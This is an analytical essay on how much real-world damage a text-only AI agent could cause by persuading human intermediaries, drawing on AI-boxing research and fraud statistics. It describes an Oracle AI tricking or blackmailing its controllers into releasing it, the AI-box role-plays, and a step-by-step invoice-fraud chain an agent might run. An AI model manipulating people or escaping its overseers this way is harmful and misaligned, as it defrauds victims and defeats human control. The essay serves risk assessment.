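# How much real-world damage an agent confined to text messaging can cause

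## What a text-only agent is and how a message becomes an act

A text-only agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose only way of affecting the world is to exchange written messages with people. It has no robot body, no bank account and no direct access to other machines. It needs a person, called the human intermediary, to do things like transfer money or open a door. The intermediary may know exactly what the message is for or have no idea.

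The idea of a text-only agent comes from AI safety, where researchers proposed boxing, or containment, for systems that people cannot fully trust. Boxing leaves a system's abilities intact but limits its channels to the world, so that it can do little harm whatever its goals. An AI that may only answer questions is called an Oracle. Its appeal, according to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), is that it can influence the world only through its user. But Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) pointed out in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfect box lets the answers out, and that a skilled Oracle might use them to trick, blackmail or bribe its controllers into giving it more control.

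Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, quantifies this worry as the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. At zero, confinement works because the messages change nothing, while at one the AI might as well be acting directly. When an agent makes the same request of many people, the corresponding measure is the compliance rate, the share of them who do what it asks.

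### Three permission levels

How much a text-only agent can bring about depends on whom it may write to and whether it may pay them.

At level 1 the agent only replies to people who write to it. For example, someone types that the oven will not light and gets back a list of things to check. The agent doesn't choose whom it talks to or when, so it can cause harm only through people who contact it. It can still influence those people. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone.

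At level 2 the agent may also start conversations with anyone. An everyday example is an assistant that emails a dozen plumbers for quotes on a new boiler and follows up with those who don't answer. This is a big step up from level 1 because the agent now picks its targets, as many as it has addresses for.

At level 3 the agent may also pay people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a site where AI agents search human profiles by skill, location and price, post a task and pay the worker once it is done. The tasks so far are small, such as confirming that a shop address exists or watering a tree. More than 776,000 people have signed up, by the platform's count. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI agent named Luna hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco, although Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, formally employs them and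 guarantees their pay.

Levels 1 and 2 cover what an agent can do with text alone. Level 3 is the comparison, because an agent with money can buy an act that it would otherwise have to persuade someone to do. The boundary is slightly blurred, because an agent without money can still persuade one person to pay another, and the recipient may never notice that the money wasn't the agent's.

### From message to damage

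A message leads to damage in five steps: contact, reply, belief or motive, act, and effect. An invented invoice fraud can show how they fit together. It is a business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and gets an organisation to send a payment to the wrong account.

Suppose a dental practice owes its builder £18,000. That is close to the average loss per case in British invoice scams in 2025, based on totals in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body. A level 2 agent tries to redirect the payment.

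At the contact stage, the agent emails the practice manager in the builder's name to say that the firm has changed banks. A spam filter may catch the email, but it is harder for the agent to find out that the practice owes the builder money. Criminals often learn of such debts by intercepting emails or taking over an email account, according to UK Finance. A text-only agent can do neither, so it would have to ask, perhaps by first writing to the builder as the practice's new bookkeeper who has mislaid the bill. Deceiving or pressuring people into giving up money, information or access is called social engineering. Official definitions vary in scope. Some of those in *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, cover only tricking a person into revealing information such as a password, while a broader one also includes fraud and unauthorised access. A level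 1 agent could not start the chain this way, because the practice would have to write to it first.

The manager replies to ask for the sort code. She could change the details without replying, but the agent learns from her reply that someone is reading and gets a chance to settle her doubts. If she ignores the email, the attempt ends.

The fraud works only if she believes the builder has changed banks. One call to the number she already has for him would stop it. The FBI gives the same advice in its *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, which says never to change payment details without checking with the intended recipient. The agent could put a different number in its email, but then it would need a person to answer the phone.

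The message becomes an act when she logs in and authorises the transfer. A rule that a second partner must approve large payments could stop her, and so could a bank that holds the payment and asks questions.

The effect is that the £18,000 leaves the practice, and it needs an account to go to. The agent has none, so it needs a money mule, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on. The mule is a second human intermediary, whom the agent must win over through the same five steps, and who may refuse, keep the money or lose it if the account is frozen.

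A case in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows how easily this last step can fail. In March 2025 an elderly house buyer in Missouri received emailed instructions, apparently from the title company, to wire over $1.3 million to an account a criminal had chosen. The FBI's recovery team got the account frozen. The account's owner was also a victim. In an overpayment scam, a fraudster had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it.

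The team froze 58 per cent of the money at stake in the 3,900 incidents it took on in 2025. The share for fraud as a whole is probably lower, because success depends heavily on speed and many victims find out late. British victims of invoice scams got back 48 per cent of their losses in 2025, but UK Finance includes in that share refunds from the victim's own bank, which move the loss to the bank and leave the criminal with the money.

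Since every step has to succeed, the rates multiply. In a made-up example, the agent writes to 10,000 firms and 5 per cent reply. A fifth of those believe the story and half of the believers pay, which is 50 firms, a compliance rate of 0.5 per cent. If half of the payments get past the banks, the agent makes 25 thefts, worth £450,000 at £18,000 each. Halving any one of the rates halves the total. A low compliance rate is therefore weak protection against an agent that can write to this many firms, but 10,000 is a generous figure, because the agent would need to know of a real debt at each one.

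### Why people act on a stranger's message

The practice manager acts on a false belief. She wants to pay her builder and thinks she is doing so. Affection, money, ideology and fear can also lead a person to act on an agent's messages.

In romance-baiting, a fraudster wins the victim's affection over weeks of messages and then steers them into a fake investment. The older name, "pig butchering", comes from the fraudsters' own word for their victims, and INTERPOL (2024) asked people to stop using it because it stigmatises victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders of the scam trade and divides the fraud into three stages. In the "hook", workers message strangers in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or wary. In the "line", they become part of the victim's daily routine.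 In the "sinker", senior staff take over, show the victim invented profits, sometimes allow a small withdrawal, and then press for larger and larger sums. Victims may still believe the investment is real at that point. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom the FBI notified in 2025, 78 per cent did not know they were being cheated.

Money is the simplest motive. The FBI's *Money Mules* describes unsolicited job offers that promise easy earnings for receiving and forwarding funds. A paid intermediary may not know the purpose. JURIST describes a hypothetical agent that tracks someone's movements by dividing the job into errands: one worker notes when a person leaves a building, another photographs an address, and a third records which car is parked outside at night. Each errand looks harmless, and the full plan is visible only to the agent and whoever instructed it. An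 agent at level 1 or 2 can also promise wages but cannot pay them itself, which limits how often the promise will work on the same person.

A text-only agent can also use ideology to get people to act, without lying to them or paying them. Someone who already wants to fight for a cause may lack only a target, a method or encouragement, and the agent can supply all of these in writing.

Criminals use threats to frighten people into acting. The FBI warns that exchange students and new immigrants in the United States may get emails from people posing as Chinese government officials, demanding payment to prevent deportation. In sextortion, the criminal threatens to publish intimate images of the victim, who is often too ashamed to ask for help.

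The way to stop a person depends on which of these motives they have. A phone call corrects the manager's false belief, but it doesn't stop someone who knows what the act is for and wants to do it. People's motives also change. The FBI sorts mules into the unwitting, who believe they are helping a partner or an employer; the witting, who ignore warning signs; and the complicit, who know their role in the scheme. Witting mules generally started out unwitting, and some keep opening accounts after bank staff have warned them. A mule who wants to stop may be threatened with violence, and then continue out of fear rather than for affection or wages.

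### What counts as damage

A message can cause financial loss, injury or death, or disruption, such as an evacuated school or a halted railway line. These harms can't be added into one figure without putting a price on a life and on a lost school day, and the total would then depend mostly on the prices chosen.

Record-keeping is uneven as well. Money is by far the best counted of the three, and the FBI's figures for 2025 show $20.9 billion in reported losses to internet crime. But the losses counted for ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, do not normally include lost business, time or wages, which make up most of the disruption. The total also leaves out victims' distress, though the agents who notified victims of investment fraud that year referred 38 of them to a specialist for suicide intervention.

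### Crimes by message as evidence about an AI

People have carried out frauds, threats and attacks by message for decades, and police, banks and courts have recorded the results, but the record for AI systems is much shorter. Human cases help fill the gap because the recipient sees only words on a screen, and the steps from those words to the act are the same whoever typed them. Much of the work is typing. In one Myanmar scam operation of about 300 people, Gressel and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the staff worked only on the hook and line stages, which consist almost wholly of text conversation.

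The other 13 per cent ran the sinker stage, laundered the money and kept the technology going. Their work is the first reason to think the human totals would overstate what an agent could do with messages alone. Human criminals often have calls, malware, cash and accomplices, and a text-only agent has none of these unless it can talk someone into providing them. The FBI counts business email compromise whether the criminals used social engineering or broke into a computer, so an unknown part of those losses could not have been caused by text alone. In gold courier scams, a person collects the victim's cash or bullion; losses in about 725 such complaints totalled $311.8 million in 2025. A romance-baiting scheme also needs a fake investment site, though a worker from a Cambodian compound told Gressel and colleagues that a copy cost little more than $200 online.

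The comparison with human scammers can also understate what an AI could do. An AI may be more persuasive than they are. In a week-long test by Gressel and colleagues, the 22 participants complied with 46 per cent of requests from an AI and 18 per cent of requests from human operators. It can also hold far more conversations. A scam worker handles dozens at once, and a syndicate that wants more has to find, house and guard more workers in compounds that police can raid. An AI is limited by computing power and the number of people willing to answer.

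## Arguments from theory about an AI without a body

A common objection to worries about AI is that a program without a body can't do much to the physical world. The usual reply is that it can get people to do the physical work. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made this argument in a 2015 essay, "No Physical Substrate, No Problem", and again in his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extended it in a 2025 book, in which a superhuman AI relies on people to act for it until it no longer needs them. *Memetic Judo #2*, a catalogue of replies to the objection, credits the shortest version to Karl von Wendt: if an AI could not change the world much without a body, neither could a human dictator, who cannot invade a country alone.

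### The argument step by step

Most of these writers imagine an AI that can also break into computers. For an agent that can only send messages, the argument needs four premises:

1. An AI can write to people at least as persuasively as a skilled human manipulator.
2. Some of the people it writes to will do what it asks.
3. What those people do can add up to large effects in the world.
4. Nobody will stop them in time.

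An AI can therefore do great damage just by sending messages. The amount of damage depends on how strongly each premise holds. If the agent gets a few people to each do something small, the result is a string of frauds like the one against the dental practice. To take over a country, it would need to get many people to do difficult things for a long time.

Alexander argues that persuasion is a skill, and that people are wrong to picture AIs as brilliant at mathematics but hopeless with people. Humans keep lions in zoos despite being weaker than them, and he suggests that an intellect as far above humans as humans are above lions might be very good at persuasion.

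The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that more intelligence must bring correspondingly more power. Nick Bostrom attributes human dominance to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity, and Davis answers in a review that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution without any such effect. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes the review. In a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, Maciej Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking being unable to talk his cat into a carrier, however well he understands cats.

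Neither the lion nor the cat is a good model for a text-only agent. People control lions with physical tools such as fences and rifles, not with language. Hawking could not persuade a cat, but he could ask a person to pick it up. The argument also doesn't require superintelligence. *Memetic Judo #2* assumes only an AI that has the skills of human experts, works faster than they do and can copy itself. This assumption is much easier to accept, especially since an AI got more compliance than human operators in the small test by Gressel and colleagues.

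The premise that some people will comply is true in its weak form, because fraudsters get people to comply every day. *Memetic Judo #2* lists people who might help: remote workers who don't know that their employer is an AI, people who think the AI is harmless or on their side, victims of blackmail, and people who already want to do harm. The would-be attackers need the least persuading, but they are rare, and a level 1 agent could not seek them out.

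An agent may not have to persuade people to do anything they object to at the time. In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) suggested that an Oracle might choose answers whose later effects lead to its release. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Alexander's example is an AI sealed in a cave that gives its guards a cure for cancer. If the guards trust the AI, they will manufacture the chemical and inject it into millions of people. Their resolve to resist manipulation doesn't protect them, because they want the cure, but a drug regulator might, because it would require years of trials first.

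In 2002 Yudkowsky staged two role-plays to test whether an AI could persuade someone who had firmly decided to refuse. He played an AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, and another person played the gatekeeper who could release it. The gatekeepers would have earned $10 and $20 by refusing, but both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Tuxedage later reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* is by a gatekeeper who lost. But the 2002 players agreed to reveal only the outcome, so nobody else can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds or whether the same approach would work with more than $20 at stake. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His rules also made the gatekeeper keep talking and forbade asking friends for advice, whereas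 someone who gets a stranger's email can delete it or show it to a colleague.

### Leaders and founders who worked at a distance

Von Wendt's dictator raises the question of how much power a person can exercise through messages alone. The Roman emperor Tiberius spent most of his last decade on the island of Capri and governed by letter. In AD 31 one of his letters, read aloud in the Senate, brought down Sejanus, the commander of the imperial guard and the most powerful man in the city, who was executed the same day. An unknown writer would have achieved nothing with the same letter. Tiberius had the authority of an emperor, and he had secretly given Sejanus's command to another officer, Macro, who sent the guardsmen back to their camp with a promise of money while other troops surrounded the Senate.

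Even a leader with devoted followers can struggle to direct them in writing. In September 1917 Lenin, hiding in Finland, wrote to the Bolshevik Central Committee demanding that the party seize power. The committee decided to keep only one copy of his letters. It voted for an armed uprising in October, after he had returned to Petrograd and argued for it in person. Conditions had also become more favourable to an uprising by then, so his presence may not have been decisive. In his last years, Osama bin Laden led al-Qaeda by courier from a house in Pakistan. The letters that American forces found there include complaints about affiliates who acted without consulting him. He also already had a reputation and an organisation before he went into hiding.

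Alexander uses Hitler as a lower bound on what a superintelligent persuader could do. Hitler relied heavily on speeches to crowds, which a text-only agent cannot give. His party won 37 per cent of the vote in July 1932, its best result in a free election, and he became chancellor the following January because President Hindenburg appointed him. He then conquered much of Europe with the army of an industrial state. Any such person is also a doubtful lower bound, because many agitators failed, some of them perhaps equally gifted, and a more skilful AI would not automatically get the circumstances that helped the successful ones.

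Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, is a much better match for a text-only agent. Nakamoto had no public reputation, institutional affiliation or known face, and in 2008 posted a design for a digital currency to a cryptography mailing list. Strangers helped build it, and the coins that Nakamoto is thought to hold are now worth billions of dollars. This shows that people will build something large for a correspondent they know nothing about.

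Besides writing messages, Nakamoto wrote the Bitcoin software and ran it to create the first coins. A text-only agent could send the code but would need someone else to run it and hold the coins for it. Alexander accordingly treats Nakamoto as a lower bound on what a programmer with internet access can achieve, not on what persuasion alone can achieve. Nakamoto's readers could inspect the code, and those who joined early stood to gain, so Nakamoto never had to get them to act against their interests. Nakamoto has apparently never spent the fortune, so nobody knows how much further action it could have bought.

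The rulers show that someone who already has power can exercise it through messages. Nakamoto shows that a stranger can build a following from nothing, at least around something useful. A harmful text-only agent would have to start with no followers and get people to do serious damage, which neither example demonstrates. It would have an advantage over these men because it could try with thousands of people at once.

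### Why people and institutions may resist

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. If listeners had routinely lost out by believing what others told them, he reasons, they would have evolved to stop listening, and communication would have collapsed. So people evolved what he calls open vigilance. They compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the reasons given, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has the listener's interests at heart. When they lack grounds for trust, they tend to reject the message.

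Mercier supports this with the poor record of mass persuasion. Field experiments in American general elections found that canvassing and advertising had almost no average effect on whom people voted for. Nazi radio propaganda increased antisemitism mainly in places where it was already strong, and could backfire elsewhere. He also stresses that many false beliefs have little effect on what people do. In 2016 many Americans told pollsters that they believed a story about a child-abuse ring run from a Washington pizzeria. Most did nothing about it, though one man went there with a rifle and fired it, injuring no one. An agent could therefore achieve belief, one of the five steps from message to damage, without getting people to act.

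Defenders of the argument can also use the pizzeria case to reply that an agent doesn't need to persuade the average person if one in a million is enough, and it can keep searching for that one. Fraudsters already work this way. Mercier discusses the theory that advance-fee scammers make their emails absurd on purpose, so that only the most credulous reply and the scammers waste little time on everyone else. An AI, which can converse with little effort, could pursue the doubtful as well. People are also least vigilant about ordinary requests. The practice manager checks the builder's email against what she knows and accepts it because she does owe him money.

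Mercier's theory also holds that vigilance includes learning whom to trust. If false invoices become common, people should come to trust emailed bank details less and telephone more often to check them. That would protect people who receive many attempts and hear about the failures, but it would do less for someone facing a well-prepared deception for the first time.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change its environment, and argue that people can limit that power even as capability grows. They expect AI's effects on society to arrive over decades, because organisations have to change their rules, training and habits before they can use it, and they do so most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also want defences close to the point of harm. For example, an AI writing a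 persuasive email often cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can scan for scams whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. They criticize experiments on AI persuasion because these often ask participants to give up little or nothing, so the results are weak evidence of whether someone would hand over their savings.

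The point about slow adoption has an obvious weakness, because criminals don't have to wait for others to adopt AI. Email, bank transfers and job sites already exist, and an AI can cheat the practice manager even if the manager doesn't use AI. The errands in JURIST's stalking example would also get past a check that looks at one task at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders have AI as well, and that banks and email providers have adapted to earlier waves of fraud. We can't tell from theory whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

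An AI that needs people to maintain its power supply and replace its chips would destroy itself by killing everyone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, thinks AI that can sustain itself without humans is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never arrive. But an AI that depends on humanity as a whole could still harm individuals, just as scammers rob some people while depending on others.

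### Predictions that data can test

Existing data cannot rule out a future AI that persuades far better than any human has. But the two sides also disagree about what people and current AI systems can achieve through messages, and on that question the evidence can favour one side.

| Question | If messages are enough | If people and institutions are strong brakes | Useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
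| Does compliance fall as the act becomes more costly? | Only slowly, if the writer has weeks to build trust | Steeply, because people check more when they have more to lose | Losses per victim |
| Whom can a stranger move to violence or sabotage by message? | Some people with no earlier commitment to the cause | Almost only people who were already willing | Court records of directed attacks and paid sabotage |
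| How large can one theft be? | As large as the sum the deceived person can release | Limited, because a second person or a bank catches most large payments | Cases of large thefts by message |
| What happens as criminals send more messages? | Damage grows roughly in proportion | Damage levels off as people and banks adapt | Fraud losses and attempts over several years |
| Can AI beat trained people at getting others to act against their interests? | Yes, clearly | No, or only slightly | Experiments in which saying yes has a real cost |

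## Statistics on money lost to fraud by message

In 2025 the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.877 billion. Fraud made up 452,868 of the complaints and $17.7 billion of the losses. Breaches of personal and company data accounted for more than half of the remaining losses.

| Type | Complaints | Losses | Mean loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
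| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Tech support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Employment | 24,688 | $363 million | $14,700 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |
| All fraud | 452,868 | $17.7 billion | $39,100 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

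Fake cryptocurrency investments accounted for $7.2 billion of the $8.65 billion in the first row. Romance-baiting schemes usually end in such an investment. In tech support fraud, criminals pose as a company's technical support or customer service. The romance row also covers criminals who pose as a relative in distress. Victims of employment fraud think they have found a job, and either lose money or launder it for the supposed employer.

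### Why most victims lose far less than the mean

A few very large losses raise the mean. If nine people lose $500 each and a tenth loses $200,000, the mean is $20,450, close to the figure for all complaints, but the median is $500.

Most scams take little or no money from the victim, but a few take large sums. According to figures from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported by Quartz (2026), about a million people complained in 2025 of scams in which the criminal impersonated a business or an official. Roughly four in five had lost nothing. The median loss among the others was $700, though some lost more than $1 million. In the Office for National Statistics (ONS) household crime survey for England and Wales for the year to March 2025, 70 per cent of the frauds that cost the victim money cost less than £250, and 1 per cent cost £10,000 or more.

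Large losses are still common in some kinds of fraud. About one in ten people who complained to the FBI about a crime involving cryptocurrency had lost more than $100,000. These 18,589 people therefore lost at least $1.86 billion in total.

Victims seldom hand over such sums all at once. According to UK Finance, British victims made an average of 9.7 payments per romance scam in 2025 and almost four per investment scam. Purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, involved one or two. The average loss was about £14,900 in an investment scam, £6,200 in a romance scam and £671 in a purchase scam. These figures fit the prediction that people will agree to costly acts if the writer has time to build trust. But the statistics leave out everyone who ignored or refused the same request, so they can't show how quickly compliance falls as the amount requested rises.

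### How the figures mislead

Anyone who thinks they are a victim can file a complaint on the FBI's website. Analysts review complaints where they see a need, give each one a crime type and adjust the loss. According to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026), the totals rely entirely on what people submit. A complaint is not a proven crime, and a victim may misremember the sum or include profits that never existed.

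Many more victims never complain. The ONS survey implies about 4.2 million frauds in a year, while Action Fraud, then the police reporting service, recorded 299,046, or 7 per cent. Most of the frauds in the survey involved bank accounts or cards, and banks fully refunded 85 per cent of the victims who lost money that way, so many had little reason to go to the police. People who lose their savings probably report it more often, although shame may stop some of them. The true losses may therefore not be fourteen times the recorded ones.

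Adding the categories together can count the same losses twice. Each complaint to the FBI has only one crime type, but analysts can also label it as involving cryptocurrency or AI. Losses in cryptocurrency complaints came to $11.4 billion, and most of that money also appears in the investment row. AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026), from the American organisation for older people, lists both totals among the costliest crimes, so a reader could add them together by mistake. Romance-baiting has to go under either romance or investment, so the romance total of $929 million probably understates what criminals gain from feigned affection.

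The types the FBI lists account for about 768,000 complaints and $20.3 billion of the losses. Nearly a quarter of complaints are therefore missing from the breakdown, but they involve little money.

Some victims get their money back. The $679 million that the FBI's recovery team helped to freeze equals about 3 per cent of all reported losses, so these recoveries hardly change the American total. Refunds matter much more in Britain, where the law requires banks to refund many victims. UK Finance counts losses before refunds, and victims got back 61 per cent of what criminals tricked them into sending in 2025. The share was 78 per cent for purchase scams and 48 per cent for investment scams.

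### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's report on 2025 was the first to have a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* (2026). The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4 per cent of the total, and a mean of about $39,900 per complaint. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the losses. Only 135 complaints of business email compromise mentioned AI, but they involved $30 million.

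These numbers are a poor measure of how much fraud AI carries out. A practice manager who receives a well-written email about her builder's bank details cannot tell that an AI wrote it, so she would not mention AI in her complaint. The label requires only a reference to AI, so it could also be applied to a complaint about a human swindler who sold shares in an imaginary AI company.

British figures also depend on victims suspecting that AI was used. According to the City of London Police, victims named AI as a factor in 193 reports in 2024–25, with losses of £1.2 million, and in 956 reports in 2025–26, with losses of £9.6 million. Criminals are probably using AI more, but victims may also have become quicker to suspect it.

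### Britain, other countries and the world

In 2025, British banks recorded £576.4 million lost to authorised push payment fraud, in which the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. This is the British category closest to what a text-only agent could do. Another £703.4 million was lost through payments that the account holder never authorised, mostly made with stolen card details.

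Police figures for the same kinds of fraud are much higher than the banks'. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) puts investment fraud at £879.8 million, about four times the banks' £221.5 million. FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* gives the police total for romance fraud, while the banks' figure is £39.2 million. The police record whatever loss a victim reports, whereas the banks count confirmed transfers from their customers' accounts, which may leave out money that victims paid by card or moved through other firms. A single national figure for losses can therefore be several times too high or too low, even where record-keeping is good.

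Losses to business email compromise differ much more between the two countries. British banks recorded £47 million (about $60 million) in 2025 for false invoices and messages from people posing as a chief executive. The American figure of $3.05 billion is around fifty times as large, for a population five times the size. Part of the gap arises because the FBI includes thefts that began with a computer break-in and complaints from people abroad. British banks also check whether the name on a payment matches the account, which makes payments harder to redirect.

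The FTC's total for scam losses in the United States was $15.9 billion in 2025, but it can't be added to the FBI's. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* explains that the FTC pools reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so many losses could appear in both totals.

Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre counted A$2.03 billion in scam losses in 2024, about a quarter less than in 2023. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. The width of that range reflects how uncertain loss estimates are where few victims report. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells fraud-detection software, estimates that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion in 2025, but no official count supports a figure of that size.

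Most cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger, so researchers can trace the money instead of relying on victims' reports. In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* (2024), the finance researchers John Griffin and Kevin Mei started with addresses to which romance-baiting victims had sent money and followed the transfers to exchanges, where cryptocurrency can be converted into ordinary currency. They traced at least $75.3 billion into suspicious exchange accounts between January 2020 and February 2024, or roughly $18 billion a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that up to $17 billion went to scam-linked addresses in 2025, according to Particle News.

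Both estimates are more than double the $7.2 billion that victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud reported to the FBI. A gap that large is plausible for a worldwide crime that many victims hide, but tracing can overcount or undercount. An account that launders the proceeds of romance-baiting may launder other criminals' money too, which would inflate the total. The total also omits money sent to addresses that no victim has reported and that don't connect to a known scam address.

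### Losses over time

Reported losses in the United States rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, while complaints rose by only about 27 per cent. The growth therefore came mainly from larger losses per complaint, which averaged about $5,300 in 2020 and $20,700 in 2025.

British losses to authorised push payment fraud grew much less, from £421 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025, and they fell in two of the years between. UK Finance separates payments that a criminal redirects, as in the dental practice example, from payments to a fraudster the victim meant to pay. Redirected payments fell from over half of the losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Losses from payments to the intended recipient rose 35 per cent in 2025. A bank can warn a customer that the account name doesn't match the intended recipient's, but that warning doesn't help someone who wants to pay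 the seller of a fake investment they believe is real.

British figures give some support to the view that people and institutions adapt. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, recorded 62 per cent more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while losses across the industry rose 19 per cent and cases 7 per cent. BioCatch has a commercial interest in reporting a growing threat, and its count of attempts and the industry's loss figures don't cover the same set of accounts. Still, the British figures suggest that losses don't necessarily rise as fast as attempts, though the American figures show that losses can grow very quickly.

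### How much of it text alone could have done

No agency records whether a fraud used only text, but the FTC records how the criminal first made contact. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) lists losses of $2.1 billion for social media, $639 million for text messages, $569 million for email, and $1.1 billion each for phone calls and for websites or apps. Social media, text messages and email, the three mainly written channels, make up 60 per cent of the sum. However, the five figures cover only about a third of the FTC's total losses, a contact on social media may be an advertisement, and a fraud that begins in writing can continue by phone.

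Sending text messages in bulk seems to work badly as a way to defraud people. Criminals used texts more often than any other means of contact, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, but texts account for only 7 per cent of the reports with a loss in the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026).

Phone calls play a larger role in British data. The ONS found that when victims had any contact with the criminal, it began with a call in 39 per cent of cases and online, by email or by text in 49 per cent. In 79 per cent of all frauds there was no contact, usually because the criminal used stolen card or account details. A text-only agent could not commit those frauds because it cannot use the details itself.

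The table below estimates, based on judgement, the text-only share of the losses in the FBI's figures. The low estimate counts a loss only if messages alone would probably have been enough to make the victim pay. The high estimate also counts losses where the agent would have to talk someone into supplying a missing piece, such as a website, and it assumes that written chat could replace some calls.

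| Type | Losses | Usually needed besides text | Text-only share | Text-only losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65bn | A fake trading site or app | 10–90% | $0.86–7.78bn |
| Business email compromise | $3.05bn | Often a hacked email account, sometimes a call | 20–60% | $0.61–1.83bn |
| Tech support | $2.13bn | Calls, often control of the victim's computer | 0–25% | $0–0.53bn |
| Romance | $0.93bn | Photographs, sometimes calls | 50–90% | $0.46–0.84bn |
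| Government impersonation | $0.80bn | Calls, sometimes a courier | 10–50% | $0.08–0.40bn |
| Jobs, advance fees, lotteries, extortion, overpayment, charity | $0.87bn | Sometimes false documents or a website | 50–90% | $0.43–0.78bn |
| Undelivered goods, property | $0.78bn | An online listing | 10–75% | $0.08–0.58bn |
| Cards, cheques, identity theft, counterfeits | $0.50bn | Stolen data or physical goods | 0% | $0 |
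| Everything outside fraud | $3.18bn | Usually malware or a break-in | 0–10% | $0–0.32bn |
| Total | $20.9bn | | 12–63% | $2.5–13.1bn |

Tech support gets a low share because the FBI treats it, along with government impersonation, as call-centre fraud. Business email compromise gets a medium share because a false invoice can come from a new address, but is much more convincing when it comes from the supplier's real account during a real conversation. The 10 per cent for losses outside fraud allows for victims who gave away a password in a message, although the agent would then need a person to log in with it.

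The investment row accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the low and high totals. Nearly all the persuasion in investment fraud happens in writing, but most of these schemes also need a fake trading site. If the agent cannot get anyone to set one up, the high total falls to about $6.1 billion. The worker in Cambodia told Gressel and colleagues that a copied site is cheap, so an agent at level 3 could pay someone to build one. An agent at level 2 would need a volunteer, someone it had tricked, or a partner who expects a share.

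Both totals also apply only if the agent is allowed to write first and somebody's account is ready to receive the money. Having an account ready matters less if the agent aims only to do damage, because it doesn't need the recipient to pass the money on.

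## Single large thefts carried out mainly by message

The average business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 cost $123,000, but a few criminals have used messages to take tens of millions of dollars from a single victim. Their thefts suggest how much a text-only agent might take at once if no one stopped it.

### Fake invoices to Google and Facebook

Between 2013 and 2015, a scheme run by a Lithuanian man, Evaldas Rimasauskas, took more than $120 million from Google and Facebook. Both companies bought computer hardware from Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and regularly paid it millions of dollars at a time. CyberScoop reported that Facebook lost $99 million and Google lost $23 million.

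The scheme worked like the fraud against the dental practice. According to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison For Theft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the manufacturer and opened accounts for it at banks in Latvia and Cyprus. Employees of the two American companies then received emails that seemed to come from the manufacturer's staff, with instructions to send the money they owed the manufacturer for goods to the new accounts.

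Once the money arrived, Rimasauskas quickly moved it to accounts in several countries, including Slovakia, Hungary and Hong Kong. He explained the large transfers to banks with forged invoices, contracts and letters, which carried false signatures of the American companies' executives and false company stamps.

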